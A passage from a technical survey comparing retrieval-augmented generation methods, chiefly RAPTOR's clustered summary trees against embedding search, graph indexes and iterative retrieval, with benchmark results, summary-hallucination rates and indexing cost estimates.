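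This is soft clustering, in which one passage can join several clusters. Suppose a passage reports the price a court set for some land. A cluster about money has a weight of 0.5 and a density of 0.2 at the passage's point, and a cluster about land has a weight of 0.25 and a density of 0.6. The products are 0.10 and 0.15, so the passage has a 40% probability of belonging to the money cluster and a 60% probability of belonging to the land cluster, and it can contribute to both summaries.

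The system also has to choose K. More clusters always allow a closer fit, and with one cluster per passage there would be nothing to summarize. RAPTOR picks the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC}=\ln(N)\,k-2\ln(\hat L)$$

N is the number of points and k is the number of parameters in the model. L̂ is the likelihood, which measures how well the fitted model explains the points. The first term is a penalty for complexity and the second is smaller when the fit is better. Suppose that there are eight passages and that UMAP has reduced each to a single number. Each cluster then needs a centre, a width and a weight. The weights must add up to 1, so K clusters have 3K − 1 free parameters. With invented likelihoods, the calculation looks like this:

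| Clusters | Parameters (k) | ln L̂ | Penalty | Misfit | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −14 | 10.4 | 28 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 8 | −9 | 16.6 | 18 | **34.6** |
| 4 | 11 | −7 | 22.9 | 14 | 36.9 |

A fourth cluster improves the fit, but not by enough to pay for three more parameters, so the system would use three.

### Two ways to search it

Such a tree, built from council minutes about the Harrow Street footbridge, could have eight passages, three summaries and a root. The last two columns give invented cosine similarities to two questions.

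| Node | Content | "Why did the bridge take so long?" | "What price did the court set for the land?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | War, rising costs and a land dispute delayed the bridge | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Summary A (passages 2, 4, 6, 7) | Costs doubled, and a county loan finally covered them | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Summary B (5, 6) | The mill owner would not sell until a court set a price | 0.66 | 0.68 |
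| Summary C (1, 3, 8) | Workers petitioned, war intervened, and work began late | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Passage 1 | 1912: mill workers petition for a bridge | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Passage 2 | 1913: an engineer estimates £4,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Passage 3 | 1914: the council halts building for the war | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Passage 4 | 1920: the cost has doubled | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Passage 5 | 1923: the mill owner refuses to sell land | 0.58 | 0.50 |
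| Passage 6 | 1926: a court sets the price at £650 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Passage 7 | 1928: the county offers a loan | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Passage 8 | 1929: work begins | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Layer-by-layer search starts at the top, keeps the best k nodes, looks only at their children, and repeats down to the passages. With k = 1, the question about the delay retrieves the root, Summary A and passage 4. The question about the price retrieves the root, Summary B and passage 6. Both questions get one node per layer, even though the root doesn't help with the second. Soft clustering provides some protection against choosing the wrong summary. Passage 6 is under both summaries, so the search could still have reached it if it had taken Summary A by mistake.

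Collapsed search ranks all twelve nodes together, regardless of layer, and takes the best until it reaches a length limit, so the level of detail adapts to the question. Suppose the limit is 550 tokens, a summary takes 130 and a passage takes 90. For the question about the delay, the search retrieves the root and all three summaries. For the question about the price, it retrieves passage 6, Summaries B and A, and passages 5 and 2.

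Sarthi and colleagues compared the two searches on 20 documents from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Collapsed search did consistently better, so they used it for their main results, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, or about 20 nodes. Only the layer-by-layer version searches the tree from the top down, although Tang and colleagues describe RAPTOR in general that way. As Chucri and colleagues point out, collapsed search amounts to adding summaries to the collection and running an ordinary embedding search. The system uses the links between parents and children when it writes the summaries, but collapsed search ignores them.

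### What the tree added in the original tests

The tests used three question sets about long texts:

- **QuALITY** has multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens. Its creators guided the question writers towards questions that require reading large parts of the text.
- **QASPER** has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. Specialists wrote them from the abstracts, and other specialists answered them from the full papers.
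- **NarrativeQA** covers 1,572 books and film scripts. The question writers worked from Wikipedia plot summaries, which may favor an index that contains summaries.

QuALITY uses accuracy and QASPER uses F1. NarrativeQA's scores include ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. None of these scores counts false statements separately.

In the fairest comparison, Sarthi and colleagues kept the retriever and generator the same and changed only whether the index included the tree. The generator was UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter model with a 512-token limit, and it received 400 tokens of retrieved text. Each cell gives the score without the tree, then the score with it.

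| Retriever | QuALITY (accuracy) | QASPER (F1) | NarrativeQA (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 54.9 → 56.6 | 36.23 → 36.70 | 29.26 → 30.87 |
| DPR | 53.1 → 54.7 | 31.70 → 32.23 | 29.56 → 30.94 |
| BM25 | 49.9 → 52.1 | 26.47 → 27.00 | 23.52 → 27.93 |

DPR (Dense Passage Retrieval) is another embedding retriever. The tree helped in all nine comparisons, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the gains are small. With SBERT, the tree added half a point on QASPER and 1.7 points on QuALITY, or about 35 more right answers out of roughly 2,100.

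Other comparisons in the paper overstate how much the tree helps. On QASPER with UnifiedQA, RAPTOR leads DPR by 4.5 points, 36.6 to 32.1. But RAPTOR uses SBERT embeddings in that comparison, and SBERT without a tree scored 36.2 in the controlled test, so nearly all of the lead comes from the better embeddings. RAPTOR also leads DPR by 2.7 points with GPT-4 (55.7 to 53.0) and by 1.8 with GPT-3, but the embeddings may also account for much of those leads.

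RAPTOR's best-known result is a 20-point improvement on QuALITY, from a previous record of 62.3% to 82.6%. RAPTOR used GPT-4 for this result, while the previous record holder, CoLISA, used a much smaller language model. With GPT-3, RAPTOR scored only 62.4%, about the same as CoLISA. The comparison isn't exact, because the GPT-3 score comes from the development questions and the other two from the test questions, but it suggests that replacing GPT-3 with GPT-4 accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The paper reports no score for GPT-4 on QuALITY with an ordinary index.

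GPT-4 could also answer questions in this set without retrieval. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues, 2023) gave it the stories, truncating any that exceeded its limit of 8,192 tokens. It answered 89.2% of 500 QuALITY questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for people. The two studies used different samples and possibly different versions of GPT-4. Even so, the tree probably reduced the amount of text GPT-4 had to read for these stories rather than helping it answer more questions correctly.

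### Do the upper layers help?

Sarthi and colleagues also limited the search to certain layers of the tree. In the story they present in the main text, accuracy was 57.9% with passages alone and 73.7% with all three layers. Their appendix covers four more stories, and the results are mixed:

| Story | Passages only | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 73.7% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 83.3% |
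| 4 | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 68.4% |

The whole tree did better on three stories and worse on two. The percentages imply 17 to 19 questions per story, so the gain on the first story is three more correct answers. Across all five stories, correct answers would rise from about 62 to 67 out of 92. The results are consistent with a modest benefit, but there is too little data to establish one.

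Clustering seems to matter less than its role in the method suggests. When the researchers summarized runs of seven neighbouring passages instead of clusters, accuracy on QuALITY was 55.8%, which is 0.9 points above the index with no summaries and 0.8 below RAPTOR. About half of RAPTOR's already small gain therefore came from simply having summaries.

The share of summaries among the retrieved nodes depended on the type of text. With SBERT, it was 37% on NarrativeQA (books and films), 24% on QuALITY and 18% on QASPER (research papers). A QASPER summary covers 5.7 nodes on average, so summaries must make up at least about 18% of the nodes in those trees. The search therefore retrieved summaries on QASPER no more often than a random choice would have, which fits the half-point gain there. Summaries seem most useful for long narratives, where an answer is more likely to depend on events many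 pages apart.

### Unsupported claims in the summaries

A summary tree adds model-written summaries to the index, and these can contain hallucinations. Sarthi and colleagues checked 150 summaries from 40 stories by hand and found that six (4%) contained something not supported by the text they summarized. Most often GPT-3.5 had added a minor detail, possibly from its training data, or had drawn a wrong inference. One summary of an adventure novel described two characters as sisters, though the passages it covered neither stated nor implied this.

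None of the six errors had spread to a higher layer, but six are too few to show that errors rarely spread. The researchers also saw no effect on answers, though they give no figures for this. The sample is compatible with a true error rate between about 2% and 8%. At 4%, if a prompt holds 20 nodes and five are summaries, the chance that at least one summary is faulty is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. Most of these errors would do no harm, because few questions ask about the invented detail.

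Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated summarizing can amplify hallucinations. To counter this, they bring the source text back in at each layer. Their system selects important sentences from the original, retrieves passages that match the summary, or has the model cite passages as it writes. It then merges these extracts in place of the summaries or alongside them. They worked with court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens, using Llama 3.1 models to write the summaries.

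Replacing intermediate summaries with source text made the final summaries noticeably more faithful. With the smaller model, two of these versions gained about ten points for novels on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a text agrees with its source. The best overall results came from merging summaries alongside sentences extracted from the original. RAPTOR could use the same remedy, since its tree keeps the passages under every summary. The risk may also be lower for RAPTOR because its summaries cover a few hundred tokens at a time, while those in Ou and Lapata's first layer cover up to 8,000.

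An error in a summary is hard to detect later. If the generator repeats the claim about the sisters, a check like Self-RAG's support grade would pass it, because the claim matches the retrieved summary. The mismatch is between the summary and the original passages, which such a check doesn't compare.

Summaries are also harder to cite than leaves. *A Cybersecurity MLPS Large Language Model with Multi-Path Retrieval Fusion* (2026) notes that leaves provide original evidence that a system can cite directly. For a summary, the system can list the passages underneath, but there are about seven for a summary in the first layer and about 45 for one in the second. Checking a single sentence in a second-layer summary could mean reading nearly 4,000 tokens. Sometimes no passage contains the claim. When asked about the theme of a story about a struggling writer, RAPTOR retrieved a summary stating that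 the story was about the power of human connection. This almost directly answered the question, but the story never states it. A system should probably present such a sentence as an interpretation.

### When the documents change

Adding a document to an ordinary index only requires splitting and embedding that document. In a summary tree, a new passage can change the clusters, and every summary above it may then be out of date. Chucri and colleagues note that RAPTOR has to rebuild the whole tree after each change. Their method, adRAP, updates only part of it:

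1. It places the new passage on the existing UMAP map by looking at its nearest neighbours.
2. It adds the passage to every small cluster to which it belongs with a probability above 10%, and adjusts those clusters slightly.
3. If a cluster has grown too large, it tries splitting it into two or three.
4. It rewrites the summaries of the affected clusters and of every node above them.

Suppose someone finds another page of the footbridge minutes, about a failed attempt to borrow money in 1924. The page joins the money cluster, so the system rewrites Summary A and the root but leaves B and C unchanged. This avoids little rewriting in a tree with four summaries, but a lot in one with thousands. After many additions, the old clusters no longer fit the collection, so the system has to rebuild the tree.

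When a document is deleted, adRAP rewrites every summary above its passages. Otherwise, if the council withdraws a page because its figures were wrong, a wrong figure may remain in a summary.

Chucri and colleagues also propose a version without a stored tree, called postQFRAP. An ordinary search first retrieves a large set of passages. The system then builds a small tree from them, with summaries that focus on the question, and gives the generator a final summary. No stored tree has to be updated, but a model has to write new summaries for every question.

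### Searching with summaries but returning passages

A system can use the upper nodes to find passages without showing those nodes to the generator. NavTree, from *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal, 2026), works this way. Its upper nodes hold sentences copied from the passages below instead of model-written summaries. The search picks the ten best passages, follows only the branches that lead to them, and returns original passages. Any space left in the prompt goes to the next-best passages in the document.

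Jayraj and colleagues compared NavTree with their own copy of RAPTOR on 369 questions about 20 QuALITY stories, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator. When GPT-4o wrote RAPTOR's summaries, the result depended on how much text the generator received. RAPTOR led by 7.5 points with 256 tokens, but NavTree led by 4.9 points with 1,024. With 2,000 tokens, NavTree led 85.4% to 84.3%, a difference of about four questions.

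Their explanation is that a summary is useful by itself but wastes space alongside other passages. When they gave GPT-4o-mini either one summary or the best passage beneath it, the model answered 55.7% of 115 questions correctly with the summary and 50.4% with the passage. These summaries consisted of copied sentences, and the difference was only six questions. A longer prompt usually contains the best passages already, so a summary largely repeats them and takes up space that a passage from another part of the story could have used.

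Jayraj and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a summary tree can come from navigation. Their tests only partly support this, because changing how the search moves through the tree altered accuracy by about 0.1 points. Leaving the summaries out of the prompt seems to have mattered more. Returning only passages also helps with factual accuracy, because the generator never receives a summary with invented content and readers can check every retrieved text.

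Other systems keep the upper layers but build them without a language model. *SVD-RAG* (2026) uses a mathematical method to select existing sentences instead of generating new ones. This rules out invented sentences, though a sentence taken out of context can still mislead. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2026) describe MatRAG in *A Matryoshka Hierarchical RAG for Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering*. Each of its upper nodes stores the average of the embeddings below it instead of text, and the averages have fewer dimensions towards the top.

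With the same generator, MatRAG had an exact-match score of 60.5 on HotpotQA, and RAPTOR had 39.5. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averages, because MatRAG also searches repeatedly, using names in the retrieved documents to choose which documents to retrieve next. HotpotQA questions also require specific facts from a few documents, so a summary of a whole text is unlikely to help much.

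### Following the document's own sections

Many documents already have a hierarchy of chapters, sections and subsections. Tang and colleagues describe TreeRAG as using that hierarchy instead of clusters. *VikingRAG* (2026) reads the headings, splits the text under each heading, and writes an abstract of each section, starting at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

Finding the hierarchy can be difficult, especially in a PDF, where a heading may be just large type. *BookRAG* (2025) first detects the blocks on each page, such as titles, paragraphs, tables and images. A language model then identifies which of the detected titles are real headings and assigns each heading a level.

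A section tree makes sources easier to name, since "chapter 4" is more meaningful to a reader than "cluster 17". But it separates related passages if they are in different chapters, while RAPTOR's clusters are meant to connect them. Unlike RAPTOR, a section tree also needs a document with usable headings. However, *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes RAPTOR as limited to searching within single documents.

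*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) compares the two kinds of tree on five books and 113 questions. The section-based method placed the right chapter significantly higher in its results than RAPTOR did, and more of its passages came from that chapter. One RAPTOR summary can cover many chapters, and if all of them count, RAPTOR is almost certain to be credited with finding the right one. The researchers therefore also ran a stricter test that counts only the chapter that dominates each summary.

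Their copy of RAPTOR may have been weaker than the original. It had 141 first-layer summaries for 4,350 passages, or about 31 passages per summary if none overlap, while the original averages fewer than seven nodes per summary. Such broad summaries would match a specific question less well. The test also measures whether the search finds the right chapter, which suits questions answered in one place better than questions about a whole book.

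### Letting a model walk the tree

All these methods use a formula to compare the question with the nodes. *Walking Down the Memory Maze* (Chen, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) introduces MemWalker, which instead lets a language model choose the path. The system splits a text into segments of about 1,000 tokens, summarizes each one, and combines neighbouring summaries until it reaches a root. To answer a question, the model starts at the root, reads the summaries one level down, gives a reason and picks one. When it reaches a segment, it either answers or goes back up. It keeps text from the nodes it has visited as working memory.

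One QuALITY question asks why Ro, a young Martian, changed his mind about his people being backward. The model entered the branch about Ro's meetings with visitors from Earth and opened a segment where Ro gathers stones to throw at enemies. It judged that the answer wasn't there, went back up and opened the next segment, where Ro says he is no longer sure that Martians are backward.

Chen and colleagues tested MemWalker with Stable Beluga 2, a 70-billion-parameter model with a context limit of 4,096 tokens. The table gives accuracy on QuALITY and on questions about television and film scripts and about government reports.

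| Method | QuALITY | Scripts | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the text only | 56.7 | 62.7 | 59.4 |
| End of the text only | 70.1 | 64.7 | 50.5 |
| Embedding search | 63.1 | 63.7 | 54.0 |
| MemWalker | 67.4 | 67.3 | 59.4 |

MemWalker beat embedding search on all three datasets, though on QuALITY it led by about eight questions out of 187. Reading only the end of each text did even better on QuALITY, presumably because many answers were there. MemWalker outscored every other method tested on the longer texts in each dataset.

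The model went back up the tree on 15% to 19% of questions and answered 60% to 79% of those correctly, so it often recovered from a wrong turn. Without the working memory, accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points. The method reduced reading only modestly, since the model still read text equal to 63% to 69% of the original's length on average.

MemWalker also needed a capable model. With Llama 2 Chat 13B, it scored 39.6% on QuALITY, and asking that model to explain each choice made its results worse. Chen and colleagues concluded that only large models could navigate well enough, but their evidence is from 2023, and smaller models have improved a great deal since. With any model, MemWalker is also limited because its tree describes one fixed document, which the system never updates, as *Evolve* (2026) points out.

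*A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a model that has walked down to the first segment of a book may have trouble climbing back up and then down to the last one, so it struggles to connect distant events. The footbridge question would require such connections, because the war, the costs and the land dispute lie on different branches. MemWalker would have to rely on whatever its working memory kept from the summaries, while RAPTOR's collapsed search can take nodes from all three branches at once.

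*SproutRAG* (2026) follows several promising branches at once, from the whole document down to groups of sentences, so choosing one wrong branch does less damage. *RIT-RAG* (2026) describes a design in which a model reads a document's outline, without its contents, and opens the parts it selects. This works for one document, but the outlines of a whole collection don't fit in a prompt, so an ordinary search has to choose the document first. If the search chooses the wrong one, the model can't switch to another.

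## How do the methods compare on the same questions, and what do they cost?

RAPTOR and IRCoT beat plain retrieval in the papers that introduced them, but that advantage largely disappears when other researchers test every method with the same generator. In four such studies of multi-hop questions, RAPTOR's results ranged from matching an ordinary embedding search to scoring almost 11 points lower. Only one of the four studies included IRCoT, which also did worse than a single search.

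### Why the original scores can't be ranked

The original papers used very different generators. RAPTOR's best-known result comes from GPT-4, Self-RAG's scores come from a specially trained Llama 2, and Search-R1's come from Qwen2.5. The collections searched also range from the whole web to the passages belonging to 1,000 questions.

The number of passages can matter more than the method. In *LinearRAG*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini either the best passage or the best five. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 49.1% with one passage and 58.6% with five. None of the tree or graph methods they tested improved on the five-passage search by as much.

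The scoring method can change which system ranks higher. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, RAPTOR scored 50.1% and the five-passage search 48.6% when Zhuang and colleagues checked whether the output contained the reference answer. When they used GPT-4o-mini to judge the same answers, RAPTOR scored 42.1% and the five-passage search 43.0%.

### Multi-hop questions with one generator

The same-generator studies also include graph indexes, which store names and the connections between them. GraphRAG has a language model extract entities and their relationships, then groups closely connected entities and summarizes each group. HippoRAG starts from the parts of the graph that match the question and spreads a score along the connections to find related passages. LightRAG searches its graph for both specific entities and broader topics.

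Bao and Shi (2026) compared several of these methods in *IndexRAG*, using 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. Each dataset's collection had 6,000 to 10,000 passages. GPT-4o-mini did all the indexing and answered each question with ten retrieved items.

Their own method, IndexRAG, does some of the multi-hop reasoning in advance. It looks for names that appear in two to ten documents and has the model write "bridging facts" that combine what those documents say. One page might name Henry Edwards as the director of the silent film *Aylwin*, and another might give his birthplace as Weston-super-Mare. A bridging fact can then state that the director of *Aylwin* was born in Weston-super-Mare, so one search can find it.

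| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average exact match | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 9.8 | 29.5 | 38.5 |
| Embedding search | 50.2 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 37.1 | 47.1 |
| RAPTOR | 50.2 | 42.3 | 19.3 | 37.3 | 47.0 |
| IRCoT | 49.8 | 39.7 | 11.1 | 33.5 | 41.6 |
| FastGraphRAG, a faster relative of GraphRAG | 50.0 | 49.5 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 56.5 | 50.2 | 23.8 | 43.5 | 54.1 |
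| IndexRAG | 53.9 | 44.8 | 22.4 | 40.4 | 51.7 |
| IRCoT with IndexRAG | 54.5 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 | 55.0 |

RAPTOR scored almost the same as the embedding search, so its summary tree made no measurable difference here. IRCoT's exact match score was 3.6 points lower on average, mostly because of MuSiQue. This version of IRCoT may have been weaker than the original because it ran for only three rounds and its prompt lacked the original's worked examples.

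In the last row, IRCoT gained almost 11 points with IndexRAG's index and had the highest average in the study. This suggests that the loop itself isn't the problem, but that a loop needs a search that returns something useful at each step.

IndexRAG's gain comes from rewriting each document as a list of short facts and from adding bridging facts. On HotpotQA, the rewriting alone raised exact match from 50.2 to 53.2, and bridging facts added only another 0.7 points. On MuSiQue, the rewritten documents did slightly worse than ordinary passages, and bridging facts then added 4.3 points. Bridging facts did not improve F1 on four-step questions, probably because most of these facts connect only two documents.

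Bridging facts also carry a risk, because the generator uses them as evidence. When Bao and Shi kept the facts in the index but removed them from the prompt, the gain disappeared. They acknowledge that some of them may be hallucinated but don't measure how many.

Three other studies used the same question sets. Bonifazi and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B and averaged scores over five samples of 1,000 questions from each set. Guo, Su and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B in *R²ADAPTER*. They ran the embedding search, GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2 themselves but copied some of the other scores from the HippoRAG 2 paper, where the settings were the same. Zhuang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with five passages. The table gives averages over the three sets. The first two columns show exact match, and the last shows accuracy as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

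| Method | Bonifazi and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 39.3 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
| RAPTOR | 28.6 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| GraphRAG | 13.3 | 43.3 | not tested |
| LightRAG | 39.8 | 4.0 | 42.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 42.8 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| The researchers' own method | 46.9 | 56.3 | 55.7 |

In all four studies, the researchers' own method, or a combination that includes it, scored highest. Bonifazi and colleagues, for example, tuned their method on separate questions from the same datasets but left the others at their published settings. Comparisons between two methods that the researchers didn't invent are probably more reliable. In those comparisons, HippoRAG 2 beat embedding search in all four studies, by about 4 to 8 points, while RAPTOR never had a meaningful lead.

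Some baselines clearly didn't work as intended. GraphRAG leads LightRAG by 39 points in one study and trails it by 26 in another, on the same question sets. Differences in answer format may explain much of this reversal, since a correct answer inside a long paragraph scores zero on exact match. Some of RAPTOR's low scores could have a similar cause.

But Guo and colleagues' retrieval figures suggest a problem with the search as well. RAPTOR's top five results included 70.3% of the passages needed to answer the questions, compared with 80.1% for the embedding search. These collections contain short Wikipedia passages on thousands of subjects, and the questions ask for specific facts. A summary of loosely related passages is unlikely to help with such questions and may take the place of a passage that would.

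### Fact lookup and broader questions

A fairer test for a summary tree needs longer texts and broader questions. In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a test from old novels and medical guidelines, without entering a retrieval method of their own. Their questions range from looking up a fact to creative tasks such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. The table shows accuracy on the novels, with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

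| Method | Fact lookup | Complex reasoning | Summary | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 58.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 | 41.5 |
| RAPTOR | 49.3 | 38.6 | 47.1 | 38.0 |
| GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 64.4 | 39.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 | 48.3 |

GraphRAG did worse than the embedding search on facts but much better on reasoning and summaries, which supports the idea that graphs help with broader questions. The pattern didn't hold for the medical guidelines, where GraphRAG scored 41.9 on summaries and the embedding search scored 63.7. HippoRAG 2 was more consistent, although it also fell slightly behind the embedding search on the medical summaries.

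RAPTOR scored lower than the embedding search in seven of the eight comparisons across the two collections, including both summary tasks. RAPTOR's main advantage should be on questions about a whole book, but the "summary" questions may be narrower than their name suggests. One asks what role a Cornish boatman plays for visitors to the region, which a few passages could answer.

RAPTOR scored much higher than the embedding search on faithfulness, the share of relevant statements in a long answer that the retrieved text supports. In the creative tasks, it scored 70.9 against 47.5 on the novels and 60.0 against 35.9 on the medical guidelines. Faithfulness is the closest measure here to a count of unsupported claims.

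However, RAPTOR's prompts for the novels averaged 3,441 tokens, compared with 879 for the embedding search, so RAPTOR's answers had more text that could support them. Some of that text consisted of summaries, and a statement can be faithful to a summary that misrepresents the novel.

### What one question costs

The number of calls to a language model gives a rough idea of the cost of each question. These counts follow from the way each method works:

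| Method | Language model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answering | 1 | 0 |
| Single-step retrieval | 1 | 1 |
| Prompted rewriting | 2 | 1 for each query written |
| HyDE with N made-up passages | N + 1 | 1 |
| Corrective RAG | 1 or 2, plus about 10 passage scores from a small model | 1 or 2 |
| Self-RAG, short answer | 5 candidate answers | 1 |
| Self-RAG, six sentences | up to 55 candidate sentences | up to 11 |
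| IRCoT, three rounds | 4 | 3 |
| Search-R1, three searches | 4 | 3 |
| RAPTOR | 1 | 1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 2 | 1, plus a pass over the graph |

Corrective RAG needs the second call and the web search only when its evaluator scores the passages too low. In Yalavarthi's run, this was the case for 45.6% of PopQA questions, so the original design would average about 1.5 calls and 1.5 searches per question. Trimming the passages adds more work for the small model, which has to score every strip.

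The number of candidate sentences Self-RAG generates rises quickly with the length of the answer. If it uses five passages and keeps two drafts each round, it generates five candidates for the first sentence and ten for each later one, or 5 + 5 × 10 = 55 for six sentences. The candidates are short, and a small model can generate all the candidates for one sentence in parallel. IRCoT makes far fewer calls, but it can't start a round until the previous one has finished.

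Measured times depend heavily on the implementation. On MuSiQue, Bao and Shi measured retrieval times of 0.29 seconds for the embedding search, 0.47 for RAPTOR and 3.13 for HippoRAG 2. IRCoT with IndexRAG took 1.08 seconds and made 3.2 model calls on average. These times exclude generating the final answer.

On HotpotQA, Bonifazi and colleagues measured 3.5 seconds for the embedding search, 15.2 for RAPTOR and 76.8 for HippoRAG 2. RAPTOR's prompts were only slightly longer than the embedding search's (854 tokens against 731), so the method doesn't explain the extra 12 seconds. Their own method, MatRAG, took 1.9 seconds, which they credit to shorter vectors. But comparing a question with 10,000 full-length vectors should take only milliseconds, so something else probably accounts for most of the time saved.

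Graph methods can also produce very long prompts. Xiang and colleagues' table of average token counts for the novels lists 1,008 for HippoRAG 2, about 39,000 for GraphRAG's local search and about 101,000 for LightRAG. In their text, however, they give about 10,000 tokens for LightRAG's prompts, so the table's figures are reliable only as a broad ranking.

### What a summary tree costs to build

RAPTOR is cheap for each question because it does its extra work in advance. If each summary covers b nodes, a tree over N passages needs about

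$$\frac{N}{b}+\frac{N}{b^2}+\frac{N}{b^3}+\cdots=\frac{N}{b-1}$$

summaries. RAPTOR's summaries cover 6.7 nodes on average, so 10,000 passages require about 1,750 model calls. With 100 tokens per passage and 131 per summary, the model reads about 1.23 million tokens and writes 0.23 million. The true totals are somewhat higher when passages belong to several clusters.

For the roughly 6,100 passages of the 2WikiMultiHopQA collection, the same estimate gives 0.75 million tokens read and 0.14 million written. Zhuang and colleagues measured 0.81 million read and 0.03 million written, so the estimate is close for reading but too high for writing. LightRAG used 35.5 million tokens for reading and 51.2 million for writing on the same collection.

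Zhuang and colleagues built RAPTOR's tree in 22 minutes. Bonifazi and colleagues, running Gemma on their own server, took 4.6 hours to build it for the same question set. On that server, an ordinary index took 71 seconds to build and LightRAG's took four days.

The one-off cost can still be worthwhile if it replaces more expensive work on each question. Suppose that a company with 10,000 passages is choosing between a summary tree and a loop like IRCoT's, and that both answer its questions equally well. The loop makes four calls that read 1,500 tokens each, while the tree needs one call that reads 2,000. The loop therefore reads 4,000 more tokens per question, and it writes about 75 more. If a written token costs four times as much as a read one, the comparison looks like this:

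| | Cost, in units of one token read |
|---|---|
| Building the tree | 1,230,000 + 4 × 230,000 = 2,150,000 |
| Extra cost of the loop per question | 4,000 + 4 × 75 = 4,300 |
| Break-even point | 2,150,000 ÷ 4,300 = 500 questions |

After 500 questions, the tree has used fewer calls in total. If the documents change every week and the company rebuilds the whole tree each time, the tree needs 500 questions a week to break even. For the 21 million Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues indexed, the build would take about 3.7 million calls, and the tree would break even after just over a million questions.

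Answering a question costs about the same with a summary tree as with a single ordinary search, so savings on each question cannot recover the cost of building the tree. Building one is worthwhile only if it produces better answers, and tests that compare the methods using the same generator show little sign of that for multi-hop questions.

Indexing a small collection costs very little. Bao and Shi paid between $2.60 and $4.43 to build IndexRAG's index for each question set, and between $5.22 and $6.56 to build HippoRAG 2's. For collections of this size, the time users wait for an answer probably matters more than the cost of indexing.

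### Combining the methods

Combining methods is only worthwhile if their gains don't overlap. Yan and colleagues got a promising result by adding correction to Self-RAG. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested combinations much more widely. Their study is the only one of these to include all three families in one setup, but its main results compare pipeline stages, not individual methods.

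The researchers divided a RAG system into eight stages with several options for each. The query stage included HyDE and question decomposition, the index stage included RAPTOR, and the checking stage included versions of Corrective RAG and Self-RAG. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and judged their faithfulness. The researchers tested 167 configurations for search quality and 122 for faithfulness.

Different stages mattered for search quality and faithfulness. The choice at the index stage accounted for about 14% of the variation in search quality but less than 2% of that in faithfulness. The choice of checking method accounted for less than 1% of the variation in search quality but about 22% of that in faithfulness. The choice at the query stage also accounted for about 22% of the variation in faithfulness. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added.

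They also give the size of an effect but not its direction. In a separate test, faithfulness was highest when the checks for hallucination and answer quality were off. The checks could trigger a refinement step that discarded good evidence, and in one multi-hop example that step removed 14 of 15 passages. HyDE improved nDCG@10 by 3.1% but doubled the time of the first search.

Levy and colleagues then tried all 20 combinations of five query options and four checking options. In half of them, faithfulness differed by at least two points from the sum of the separate effects. With Speculative-RAG, which drafts answers and then verifies them, decomposition scored 4.7 points higher than that sum predicted, and a broader expansion of the query scored 4.1 points lower. The test used only 43 questions, so differences of this size are suggestive at best.

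Gains in search quality overlapped more than gains in faithfulness. The three most effective changes should together have improved nDCG@10 by 47%, but combining them improved it by only 17%. One change was to add a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, and another was to switch off a filter that favors variety among the results. Both affect which passages reach the top, so each leaves less for the other to improve. In a similar test, faithfulness improved by 32%, compared with a predicted 28%.

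A complete system with repeated checks scored 0.91 for faithfulness, compared with 0.74 for a simpler one, but took 12.3 seconds per question instead of 5.3. Such systems made 10 to 15 model calls per question. Part of the faithfulness gain may come from the wording of the prompts, because each system used its own instructions for writing answers. The scores are also imprecise, since the correlation between GPT-5.1's scores and those of a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 0.44.

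Collection size affected the ranking too. The simpler system had better search results with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but the heavier one did better from 25,000 upward. With 200,000 documents, the heavier system's nDCG@10 was 13.7% higher. The four multi-hop studies used collections of about 6,000 to 12,000 passages, so their rankings may not hold for a large company archive.

### Choosing a method for each question

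A system can also send each question to whichever method uses the least compute among those likely to answer it, as Adaptive-RAG does. Guo and colleagues used the same idea to choose between an embedding search and a graph index.

A small classifier was trained on 14,969 HotpotQA questions, each labelled by whether embedding search or HippoRAG 2 ranked the relevant documents higher. Both methods put all the relevant documents in their top five for 95% of these questions. HippoRAG 2, the graph method, was the only one to do so for another 4%, so the graph was essential for few questions.

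| What the system does | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Always uses the embedding search | 51.3 |
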